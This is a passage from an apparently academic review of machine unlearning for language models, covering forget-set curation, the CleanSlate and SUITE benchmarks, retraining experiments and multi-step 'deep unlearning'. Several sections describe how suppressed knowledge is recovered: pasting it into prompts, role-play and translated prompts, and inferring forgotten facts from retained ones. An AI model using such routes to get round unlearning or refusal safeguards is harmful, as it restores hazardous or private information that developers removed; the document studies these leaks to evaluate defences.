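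The danger also depends on the user. Someone may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule and need only an explanation of one difficult step, or details of a single reaction that is harmless on its own. A user can also paste the removed knowledge into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as though it had never been removed. Bogen and colleagues therefore think policymakers should give up on models that can do "everything but X". They compare AI models to personal computers, which have so many uses that nobody can make one incapable of misuse. A single-purpose machine such as a toaster can't help anyone design a bioweapon, but it also lacks a computer's other uses.

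This argument shows that unlearning can't guarantee safety, but unlearning may still help. Judging by the WMDP results, it probably makes some attacks harder for people who don't already have the knowledge. Bogen's team accept such partial benefits and recommend combining unlearning with other measures, such as filters and rules on acceptable use.

*SoK* bases its account of American law on a 2023 executive order on AI, which the government has since rescinded.

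### Writing down the scope

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a way to record what a request covers. They borrowed the idea of a scope from model editing, which changes particular facts in a model. In-scope examples are prompts on which the model's behaviour should change, and out-of-scope examples are prompts on which it should stay the same. If the aim is to stop toxic output, the in-scope examples could be prompts that tend to provoke it, and the out-of-scope examples could be general-knowledge questions and ordinary conversation.

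The useful part of the proposal is that it considers hard cases both in and out of scope. Hard in-scope examples include paraphrases, translations and questions that reach the target through several steps. A hard out-of-scope example is a question about econometrics when the target is economics. A developer who writes such cases down before starting can't redefine success afterwards. But someone still has to decide whether the model should keep its knowledge of econometrics, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult.

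### Who translates the purpose?

A developer who knows the purpose of unlearning still has to work out what to remove. Bogen and colleagues concede that there is "no obvious or appropriate way" to turn open-ended aims, such as forgetting Spiderman, into tasks for an algorithm. Experiments in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) suggest that searching the training data for the words of the request is not enough. The view is more useful for ruling targets out. A developer can use it to conclude that a filter won't satisfy someone who never consented to the training, but not to decide which photographs of that person to delete.

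Researchers who agree that purpose matters also draw different conclusions from the same purpose. Liu and colleagues associate copyright with removing the influence of data, but Bogen and colleagues think that in many cases the people concerned really care about outputs. *SoK* suggests that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas Li and colleagues turned to unlearning because people kept getting round refusals. These disagreements are partly about facts, such as how easily people can get round a refusal, so stating the purpose more clearly would not resolve them all.

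Bogen's team want judges and policymakers to say what counts as a reasonable effort in each field. This division of labour is sensible because courts already apply standards as vague as substantial similarity. But a developer has to choose a forget set before any court rules on it, and there is little commercial practice to follow. The survey's team found no product that explicitly offered unlearning when they looked for real cases to learn what users should submit.

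### The reply from formal definitions

Researchers who define targets mathematically agree that people use "unlearning" for different goals. They reply that each goal needs its own standard of success, and that this standard should not vary with the preferences of whoever runs the test.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose two such standards. (Triantafillou is also a co-author of the paper by Bogen's team.) "Untraining" removes the influence of the examples in the forget set. "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, removes the influence of every training example of a concept or behaviour, including those that the forget set omits. If *D_B* is the set of all training examples of behaviour *B*, and 𝒰 is the model after the update, the two goals are

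$$\text{untraining: }\ \mathcal{U}\approx\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f),\qquad \text{unlearning: }\ \mathcal{U}\approx\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_B),\qquad D_f\subseteq D_B\subseteq D$$

Training involves chance, so each side of ≈ stands for a range of possible models with different probabilities. For unlearning, the team leave the exact measure of closeness open. A common measure for untraining requires that, for every set *R* of possible models,

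$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}\in R]+\delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Suppose *R* contains the models that draw Spiderman on request, and set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If 20% of retrained models would draw him, the probability that the updated model does so must lie between 18.1% and 22.1%. Untraining can therefore fail by making the model too ignorant as well as by leaving it too knowledgeable.

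Untraining and unlearning can require very different changes to a model. Suppose a developer has found 50 of the 10,000 Spiderman images in a dataset. A model trained without those 50 would draw him about as well as before, so successful untraining should change very little. Successful unlearning would change a lot, because its reference model was trained on none of the 10,000.

The same distinction determines whether CommonCanvas fails when it draws Mickey Mouse. If the developer aimed to exclude unlicensed images, the model meets the standard for untraining, and drawing him is not a failure. Excluding Mickey Mouse himself would have required the developer to leave out the personal photographs too, since they would then belong in *D_B*.

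Once someone has fixed *D_B*, the standard of success is clear, which answers part of the objection. But deciding whether Halloween costumes belong in *D_B* raises the same translation problem. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set containing only some examples doesn't determine which behaviour it represents.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would define "machine unlearning" more strictly, as matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They regard a request like "Forget Stephen King" as a matter of policy, because the training data can't determine what it covers, and they would call fulfilling it "suppression" or "editing". They would accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each came with its own guarantee and test. They decline to say which goal is preferable, which leaves the choice to depend on the purpose.

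Their best argument for the retraining standard concerns effects that a complainant might not think to list. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, and the competitor demands that it unlearn them. The developer could stop the model from reproducing the solutions and declare the purpose fulfilled. But the solutions may have helped mainly by making the model better at mathematics in general, and it would keep that improvement. Comparing it on new problems with a model never trained on the solutions would reveal the improvement.

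The formal approach is less useful for toxic molecules. A model can work out their formulas from ordinary chemistry, so there may be no natural set of training examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition, and Yoon and colleagues would let whoever writes the safety policy decide what to remove.

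## Can a request be turned into a list of passages?

A request to stop reproducing a particular song looks like the easiest case for the text view. The song has a known wording, so a developer should be able to search the training data for it and give the matching passages to an unlearning algorithm as the forget set. Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called CleanSlate to test whether this works. Most benchmarks supply the forget set, but CleanSlate separately tests the choice of forget set, which they call "curation".

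### What CleanSlate measures

CleanSlate covers 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, and 4,616 songs from Billboard's annual Hot 100 charts for 1970 to 2025. Its goal is for the model to stop reproducing the requested works word for word while keeping its knowledge about them and its ability to recite other works.

To measure recitation, Jha's team slide a window along each work in steps of ten characters. Each window consists of 100 characters of prompt, *x*, and the 100 characters that follow it, *z*. The probability that the model continues the prompt with exactly those characters is the product of the probabilities of their tokens:

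$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

A window is extractable if *p_z* is at least 0.001, meaning the model would recite it at least about once in a thousand attempts. This test is stricter than it sounds, because if *z* is 25 tokens long, the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 0.76 at a typical step (0.76²⁵ ≈ 0.001).

A work counts as extractable from a model if at least 5% of its windows are. Each request consists of 50 such works, except the one for OLMo-3-7B, for which only 38 qualified. The same song can be extractable from one model and not from another, so the requests differ between models. On average they include only one or two books, so CleanSlate is mainly a test of songs.

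Models can reproduce only small parts of even the requested works, and choruses are much easier to extract than verses. For Llama 3.1 8B, 599 of the 8,513 windows in the requested works were extractable.

A separate set of 12,088 questions tests whether facts about the works survive. One asks where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (the "cupboard under the stairs"). The questions avoid titles, authors and dates, which a model could know without knowing anything about the content. Jha's team also dropped any question that neither of two other models could answer, because answering it might require having memorised the work. Before unlearning, the six models in the main experiments answered between 22% and 35% of the questions.

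### How a song spreads through a corpus

Jha's team use the term "corpus footprint" for all the text that might help a model recite a work. They estimate its size by finding runs of words that occur in both the work and the corpus. "Coverage" at length *n* is the share of the work's words that fall within a matching run of at least *n* words.

Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" has a coverage of 94.2% at five words and 56.4% at 25 words in a corpus used for the later stages of training OLMo 3. Five-word matches mean little, since any large corpus contains many common phrases, but 25-word matches are unlikely to be coincidences. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, Jha's team found the words in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming answer that used them as filler text, a sandwich review and a website of pickup lines.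 A developer who deleted only the lyrics pages would miss these other documents.

Copies of a text can appear online quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a January 2025 web crawl already contained all of its lyrics in matching passages of at least 50 words.

Supporting text can also be older than the work. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" came out after the cutoff date of the OLMo corpus, yet the corpus covers about 20% of the song when matching seven-word sequences, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If someone asks a developer to remove the song from a model, it isn't clear whether the developer should also remove the poem. Removing the shared words would stop the model from quoting the poem, which nobody asked to have removed.

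These counts omit part of the footprint, because the search misses translations, paraphrases and copies that differ in case or spacing. They may also include documents that did not contribute to the recitation. Jha's team found that extraction probabilities peak where matches are densest, typically in choruses and famous quotations, but they don't claim that the matches cause the recitation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation. Among code sequences that a Pythia model learned in a similar way, the memorised ones had a median overlap count of about 6,000 with the rest of the fine-tuning data, against 3,100 for the others.

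A model can recite some text without having been trained on it. Two of the models assign a high probability to parts of another Weeknd song, "Drive", which came out after both models did. In those parts the prompt and its continuation are nearly identical, so a model can continue the chorus by repeating the prompt.

### What the forget sets achieved

Jha's team tried three ways of searching for the requested works. Two used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, on different training corpora. The third, Infini-gram, looked for the longest exact matches. Each search produced up to 128 windows per work. For comparison, the team also gave the algorithm every window of the requested works. This shows what happens when search is not the obstacle, but no developer should choose a forget set this way in practice, because it includes all the windows used in the test.

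The table gives the results with SimNPO, averaged over six models: Gemma-3-12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-9B and the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3. The percentages are net reductions in the number of extractable windows. The last column is the average change on six general tests, in percentage points.

| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
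| BM25, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
| BM25, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Infini-gram, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| The test windows themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

The searched forget sets damaged works outside the request at least as much as those in it. The 21% average is not typical of any model, because the reduction for the requested works was between 39% and 48% for the two largest models and under 3% for OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. On Llama, the searched forget sets removed more than half of the extractable windows in other works but at most 29% of those in the requested works. Only OLMo-3-32B consistently lost more of the requested works than of other works.

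The test windows removed almost everything in the request and most of what was outside it. Average accuracy on the factual questions fell by 6.5 percentage points from about 29%, a loss of more than a fifth. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 12.8%, so a request to stop reciting certain works also removed most of the facts it could give about songs and books.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of passages, because the forget sets also differ in size. For OLMo-3-32B, BM25 produced 2,737 windows from the pretraining text, while the test set contained 67,323. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so the larger set led to about 25 times as many updates.

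The algorithm mattered just as much. Jha's team ran SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU with the same forget sets on three of the models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B). The SimNPO averages below differ from those above because they leave out the other three models.

| Source of the forget set | Algorithm | Requested works | Other works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
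| BM25, pretraining text | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining text | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| The test windows themselves | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| The test windows themselves | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| The test windows themselves | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

RMU's 32.8% is the average of 97.0% on Llama, 1.6% on Qwen and −0.2% on OLMo. Llama's score on the general tests also fell by 38.5 points, so RMU had badly damaged the model. UNDIAL's average of 98.2% is more meaningful because its lowest result across the three models was 96.7%.

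UNDIAL's success shows that search had found usable material. An earlier conference abstract by Jha and colleagues had left this in doubt, because it said that forget sets found by search often led to weak suppression. But some of the gap between UNDIAL and SimNPO may come from their settings. UNDIAL made two passes through the data and weighted forgetting and retaining equally, while SimNPO made one pass and weighted forgetting only an eighth as much as retaining.

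UNDIAL did almost equally well with the searched passages and with the test windows, and it suppressed other works by about 84% in both cases. Jha's team suggest that the works share supporting text, so weakening one weakens others. The results for songs fit this explanation, since songs share many stock phrases. With SimNPO and the test windows, other songs lost 99.5% of their extractable windows and other books lost 66.9%. But the algorithms may instead have taught the models not to recite lyrics in general. The retain set contained only Wikipedia text, so training did not reward a model for continuing to recite songs outside the request.

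### Completing text that was never in the training data

CleanSlate tests only updates to finished models, so it can't show what would happen if a developer removed the passages and retrained. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did retrain, in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every document. If the model continued with exactly the next 25, they added the 50-token sequence to a removal list. For their 1.6-billion-parameter model, the list had 151,598 sequences. They then used the list to filter the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

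| Text removed from the training data | Training tokens kept | Listed sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing a run of 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing a run of 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing a run of 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Removing exact copies therefore left 40% of the sequences intact. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences it had never seen word for word.

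Liu and Choquette-Choo's team searched the training data for text close to a few randomly chosen surviving texts and found near-duplicates of each one. A passage from the US Constitution, for example, survived because other pages quoted it with small changes. After the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns such as the alphabet or the ten times table. The team found no case of a model composing a distinctive text independently.

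Altered copies of a sequence can together leave a stronger trace in a model than one exact copy. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) showed this by planting sequences in training data and measuring how reliably a test could tell that a model had been trained on them, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.68 for ten copies with about a third of the tokens replaced, and 0.59 for a single exact copy.

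Liu and Choquette-Choo's team fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a recent text, such as a *New York Times* article, with enough tokens replaced that no run of a chosen length matched the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts from copies in which half the tokens were random. Nobody would write such data by accident, but the result shows that no fixed length of match can define whether a text is present in a corpus.

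### Choosing passages by their influence

If matching words is an unreliable guide, a developer could look for the training examples that actually affect the output. Influence functions estimate how much the model's loss on an output *q* would change if training had left out an example *z*:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)$$

The two gradients describe how the loss on each text responds to changes in the parameters. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. A high score means that learning *z* should have made *q* more likely. Computing *H* exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

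*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version to build both the forget set and the retain set from an unwanted output. Examples whose gradients point the same way as the output's go into the forget set, and those whose gradients point the opposite way go into the retain set. To save time, the method compares short random summaries of the gradients.

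In one test, the team fine-tuned an OLMo model on 52,000 ordinary instructions and 5,000 that began with "Howdy!" and had science-fiction answers. They then tried to remove the science fiction with gradient ascent and a retain loss. When the team's method chose the forget set, a classifier gave the resulting answers an average probability of 0.91 of not being science fiction. The average was 0.57 with a forget set found by BM25 and 0.87 with one chosen from the labelled science-fiction examples. The team's method also kept more of the ordinary answers than either alternative.

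The examples responsible for a behaviour are not always the best ones for removing it. This complicates the text view, which uses the forget set both to define the target and to update the model. But the unwanted data came from a fine-tuning set of 57,000 examples with an obvious marker. Jha's team consider the same task an open problem for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

The scores are also hard to trust. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked them by training small models with and without chosen material. For some grammatical patterns, the influential examples usually contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. With one approximation on Wikipedia data, 66% mentioned only one part.

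Those sentences may not be mistakes. Sindlinger's team removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of each fact the model had learned, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5%. That is the net change. The retrained model lost 261 of roughly 660 facts but gained others, apparently because the filter had also removed some tempting wrong answers. Most of the original facts survived, so something other than the obvious sentences must have supported them.

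### What defenders of the text view can answer

Defenders of the text view can object that CleanSlate uses the wrong standard, because it measures what a model recites rather than the influence of particular passages. Under the standard that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, a model that still recites a song because other pages quote it has correctly forgotten the deleted pages. This objection is consistent, but defenders who make it can no longer claim that deleting a text is a way to stop a model from reciting it.

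A request can be turned into a list of passages, but the list is longer than people expected. Liu and Choquette-Choo's results support this. Deleting everything that shared a run of ten tokens with a listed sequence removed only 1.6% of the training data and stopped the model from completing 97.4% of the sequences. Nobody had to interpret the meaning of a passage to apply this rule. However, the experiment removed everything on the model's list of recited openings at once, so it doesn't show whether a developer could remove 50 songs this way and leave the others intact.

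They can also blame the algorithms for the damage to other works. Repeating CleanSlate with other songs in the retain set would test this. If the models still recited those songs, the passages would have been a good enough specification.

None of these answers deals with "Red Terror". A rule based on matching words would remove the poem, and a rule based on origin would keep it and probably leave part of the song extractable. The developer has to choose between these rules on grounds other than the song's wording. The text view is easier to defend for a private document that nobody has quoted than for a famous song. Zhu and colleagues avoid the search by having a language model write the forget set, but their method targets whole subjects instead of listing passages.

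### Retraining without the whole footprint

An experiment could settle much of this by combining CleanSlate's requests with retraining. Researchers would train one model on a full corpus and four more on reduced versions of it:

1. one without complete copies of the 50 requested works;
2. one that also lacks every quotation and near-duplicate of them;
3. one that also lacks older sources such as the 1910 poem;
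4. one without an equal amount of unrelated text, as a control.

They would then measure how well each model recites the requested works and other works, and how many factual questions it can answer.

Two papers have tried this for facts. *Rewriting History* (2025) removed text that mentioned both parts of a fact from batches of training data, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. Removing every mention of the entities stopped the learning completely, but changed far more of the data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found much the same for facts in Persian. Its control removed a similar amount of other text and left accuracy almost unchanged.

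The experiment need not be prohibitively expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments within a single training run by altering 1.8% of the data, and their results matched those of five earlier studies. Researchers could similarly plant invented songs in a corpus, some as full copies and some only as scattered quotations, and know exactly which passages came from each song. The experiment would still need some real songs, because invented ones would lack the decades of cultural reuse that make "Never Gonna Give You Up" a difficult case.

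If the second model stopped reciting the 50 works but still recited the others, the request could be turned into a list of passages, and the damage in CleanSlate would have come from the algorithms. If it stopped reciting the other works too, and the control did not, the works would share so much supporting text that no list could separate them. If only the third model stopped reciting the 50 works, the developer would have to decide whether to remove the song even though the poem would be lost with it.

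## Where should forgetting stop?

Suppose someone asks a developer to make a model forget the Challenger disaster. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. The model should stop giving these and other facts about the accident, however a user asks for them. But the person didn't ask the developer to remove facts about the shuttle's earlier flights, the other shuttles or the rest of the space programme, so the model should presumably keep those.

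*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to study the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. The facts to forget fit on a page, but the model has to forget each of them in every possible wording. It should keep everything else it has learned, which nobody can list in full.

### Twenty-five facts about Challenger

Their benchmark, SUITE, covers Challenger and three other topics: the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the fact and asks, for example, which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question omits the name and asks, for example, how long after liftoff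 the disaster of January 1986 happened. Only the test set contains indirect questions.

Every question comes in 15 versions, and different language models wrote the training and test versions. Under the worst-case test, a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version of any question about it.

The retain questions on related subjects form 16 tiers. Tier 0, the closest to the disaster, covers the shuttle Challenger itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia and its own disaster, then other accidents and space missions. Further questions test the effect of superficial resemblance. One is how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which has the same form as a forget question. Another is the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench that shares only a name with the shuttle.

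Peleg's team also built a smaller training set in the style of an older benchmark, with only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on each set and ran the full SUITE test on each resulting model. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts the model still revealed in the worst case and the percentage of retain questions it answered correctly.

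| Method | Older data: facts revealed | Older data: retained | SUITE data: facts revealed | SUITE data: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

The older kind of test would have missed NPO's failure. When asked only direct questions, the NPO model revealed only 16% of the facts. It also answered 76.5% of the older test's retain questions, compared with 27.7% for the original model, because that test reuses the retain questions from training.

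For NPO, the overall share of facts revealed fell from 96% to 12%. Most of this improvement came from reverse questions, which are included in the SUITE training data. The share of facts revealed by those questions fell from 92% to zero. For direct and indirect questions together, it fell only from 28% to 12%, which is still useful progress because indirect questions were absent from training.

RMU failed with both training sets, and a stronger update did not help. At the highest learning rate Peleg's team tried, the model still revealed 76% of the facts, while its MMLU score fell from 58.0 to 23.5, about the level of guessing.

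The team chose each method's settings by its results on the Challenger topic, which probably makes the scores with SUITE data look better than they should. When they used those settings to unlearn all four topics one after another, the model revealed an average of 29% of the facts after NPO and 3% after JensUn++.

### What the retain set does

Peleg and colleagues write that the retain set "defines the effective forget set". In the older training data, the word "Challenger" appears only in the forget set. The forget loss would fall whether an update blocked the disaster, the whole shuttle or the word itself. Only retain-set examples about the shuttle, or about other things with the same name, can steer the algorithm towards the update the developer wants.

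The models trained on the older data did forget too much. The original model answered 44% of the tier 0 questions, the NPO model answered 16%, and the RMU and JensUn++ models answered none. The team also asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to repeat. Only the JensUn++ model gave the right answer, L. RMU's disruption affected every capitalised "Challenger" but not the lowercase "challenger".

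The claim about the retain set convincingly explains where forgetting stops, but how far forgetting reaches also depends on the forget set, as NPO's results on reverse questions show. SUITE changes both sets at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The clearest sign that the retain set matters is probably gradient ascent's retain score, which nearly doubled.

Even with the better data, the closest knowledge was the hardest to protect. After the model had unlearned all four topics, its average tier 0 score fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++, 24.0% with NPO and 17.3% with gradient ascent. *What Should LLMs Forget*, the paper on knowledge associations, also reports that answers to retained questions deteriorated most when their internal representations were close to those of the forget set. Its remedy is to sample these close neighbours more often during training.

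General tests can miss this damage. *RA²* (2026) reports that models can keep their MMLU scores after unlearning but fail at a harmless task when the prompt also mentions something related to the forgotten subject. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, unlearning also suppressed songs and books that were not meant to be removed.

Someone also has to decide what counts as close to the target. *RippleBench* (2025) measures how the effects of unlearning change with distance from the target, and lets the tester define distance by search rank, similarity of meaning or the number of links in a knowledge graph. Different measures can give different results. For example, Challenger Deep is close to the Challenger shuttle in spelling but far from it in subject. In SUITE, a language model proposed the tiers and people corrected them, so the boundary is partly an editorial judgement. Peleg's team warn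 that companies could also use unlearning to delete information that is merely inconvenient to them.

### Teaching the model to refuse

JensUn++ trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal, which for Llama is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, it trains the model to match its original probabilities. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The combined loss is

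$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where *g_f* and *g_r* are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the model's logits, ε is a tiny constant, and λ_f and λ_r are fixed weights. Early in training the model still matches its original self on the retain set, so *g_r* is small and *g_f* is large. The factor α then scales the forget loss down so that it doesn't overwhelm the other term.

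The refusal starts immediately in half of the forget examples and after a few tokens of the original answer in the rest, so the model also learns to break off an answer it has begun. After unlearning all four topics, the JensUn++ model never answered forget questions with gibberish, whereas the earlier JensUn did so 77% of the time. Role-playing prompts and questions in French or Spanish did not increase the share of facts JensUn++ revealed. These tests measure only outputs, so they show very good suppression but can't establish that the facts were removed.

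### Facts that follow from other facts

A model that has lost the fact that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff might still contain the times of liftoff, 11:38:00, and breakup, 11:39:13. Anyone who gets both times from the model can subtract to recover the 73 seconds.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that a model has properly forgotten a fact only if nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. Let *K* be the set of facts the model knows and *R* a set of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) contains those facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. If unlearning removes the facts in *U*, the model has deeply unlearned a target fact *k* when

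$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\;R)$$

A set *U* is minimal if it meets this condition and no smaller part of it would. There can be several minimal sets for the same target. Take a family based on the paper's example, with an invented daughter called Nora. The model knows five facts:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Camila's husband is Xavier.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Camila's child is Nora.
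5. Wyatt's sister is Nora.

The target is fact 1, which follows from other facts by two of the paper's rules. If a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child, so facts 2 and 3 imply fact 1. If a woman has a child who is someone's sister, that person is her child too, so facts 4 and 5 also imply fact 1. (The rules ignore stepchildren.) The developer must therefore remove fact 1, either fact 2 or fact 3, and either fact 4 or fact 5, which gives four minimal sets of three facts each.

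No option is logically better than the others. Removing facts 2 and 4 erases Camila's marriage and her daughter from the model. Removing facts 3 and 5 keeps those but erases Wyatt's father and sister. If Camila made the request, it seems fairer to remove facts from her own entry, although Xavier and Nora might object to that as well. The developer might also consider what users can find elsewhere. If the marriage is in a public register, removing it from the model does little good, because a user can look it up and needs only fact 3 from the model.

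Wu and colleagues measure success by recall, which compares the facts the model lost with whichever minimal set *U*\* they match best:

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^{*}}\frac{|U\cap U^{*}|}{|U^{*}|}$$

Their second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. A model that lost only facts 1 and 2 would have a recall of 2/3 and perfect accuracy. But someone could still work out the secret from facts 4 and 5, so only a recall of 1 meets the definition.

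The experiments used 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The team's algorithm found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. The team fine-tuned four models on the data, then used four methods to try to make each model forget 55 facts, one at a time.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result at a recall of at least 0.8 was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, with an accuracy of 0.77. The model therefore lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts in forgetting a single relationship, and it might still have been possible to infer that relationship from the facts that remained. Most of the lost facts were close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

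### Leaks through several steps

Later benchmarks test for such leaks with real-world facts. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes its data from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. If the fact to be forgotten is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, the tests include a question asking which physicist who developed relativity won the prize.

On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 0.635 out of 1 for forgetting on direct questions, 0.406 on multi-step questions and 0.209 on questions that reversed the fact. The team's own method, NEDS, which combines NPO with ordinary training on ten facts near the target, scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions and 0.725 on reversed ones. It scored 0.698 on retained facts, slightly below the original model's 0.728.

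Dahal and colleagues accept a retained fact only if it lies more than three links from the forgotten answer and involves an unrelated type of relation. This rule makes the test unambiguous, because a retained fact can't help anyone reconstruct the target, but it also excludes the facts people are most likely to dispute. Under the same rule, a test about the Challenger disaster could include who built the shuttle but not when its crew died.

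Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, point out that most multi-step tests use only chains, where the answer to one question leads to the next. They add five other forms of reasoning. Two of these are elimination and modus tollens, which argues that a premise is false because its consequence is false. Forget quality here is the percentage of the original accuracy that the model has lost, so a negative value means that it answers better than before. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

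| Method | Single-step | Chain | Modus tollens | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −43.9 | 71.0 |

Task arithmetic has a forget quality of 63.5 on a chain test, but modus tollens questions reduce it to 27.6. Chain questions are not always harder to defend against than direct ones, perhaps because the model fails a chain question if it has lost either link, including one that unlearning was not meant to remove.

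The low scores for elimination are harder to interpret because the questions may give away the answer. For example, a model might be told that one of Challenger, Discovery and Atlantis never came back from a flight and that Discovery and Atlantis always did, then be asked which was lost. A model that had never heard of the accident could answer this. Running the same questions on a model without the forgotten facts would show how much of the apparent leak comes from the questions. Even so, the wide variation supports the paper's main point that a good score on one form of reasoning is weak evidence about the others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) likewise found that tests often overestimate forgetting when they ignore related facts.

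### Cutting the paths

If related facts let a user reconstruct the target, the developer could try to find and remove those facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* with a three-stage method called DUMIC.

1. It searches for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the target fact. It asks the model what it knows about each entity, and also decodes the model's intermediate layers to find entities that the answer leaves out.
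2. A language model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target. DUMIC discards the paths that fail, along with facts the model being edited doesn't know.
3. It chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path. The cost of removing a fact *t* is *u*(*t*), the model's confidence in it.

The last stage is a minimum cut, a standard problem in graph theory:

$$C^{*}\in\arg\min_{C\ \text{cuts every path}}\ \sum_{t\in C}u(t)$$

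In Camila's family, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for her marriage, 0.6 for Wyatt's father, 0.8 for Nora being Camila's child and 0.7 for Nora being Wyatt's sister. The cut with the lowest total confidence removes the facts about the father and the sister, with a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. DUMIC thus uses confidence to make the choice that logic left open, but confidence is a questionable measure of how much a fact matters. A model may have low confidence in a fact about a private person's parents because few pages mention them, and the person may care about that fact more than any other.

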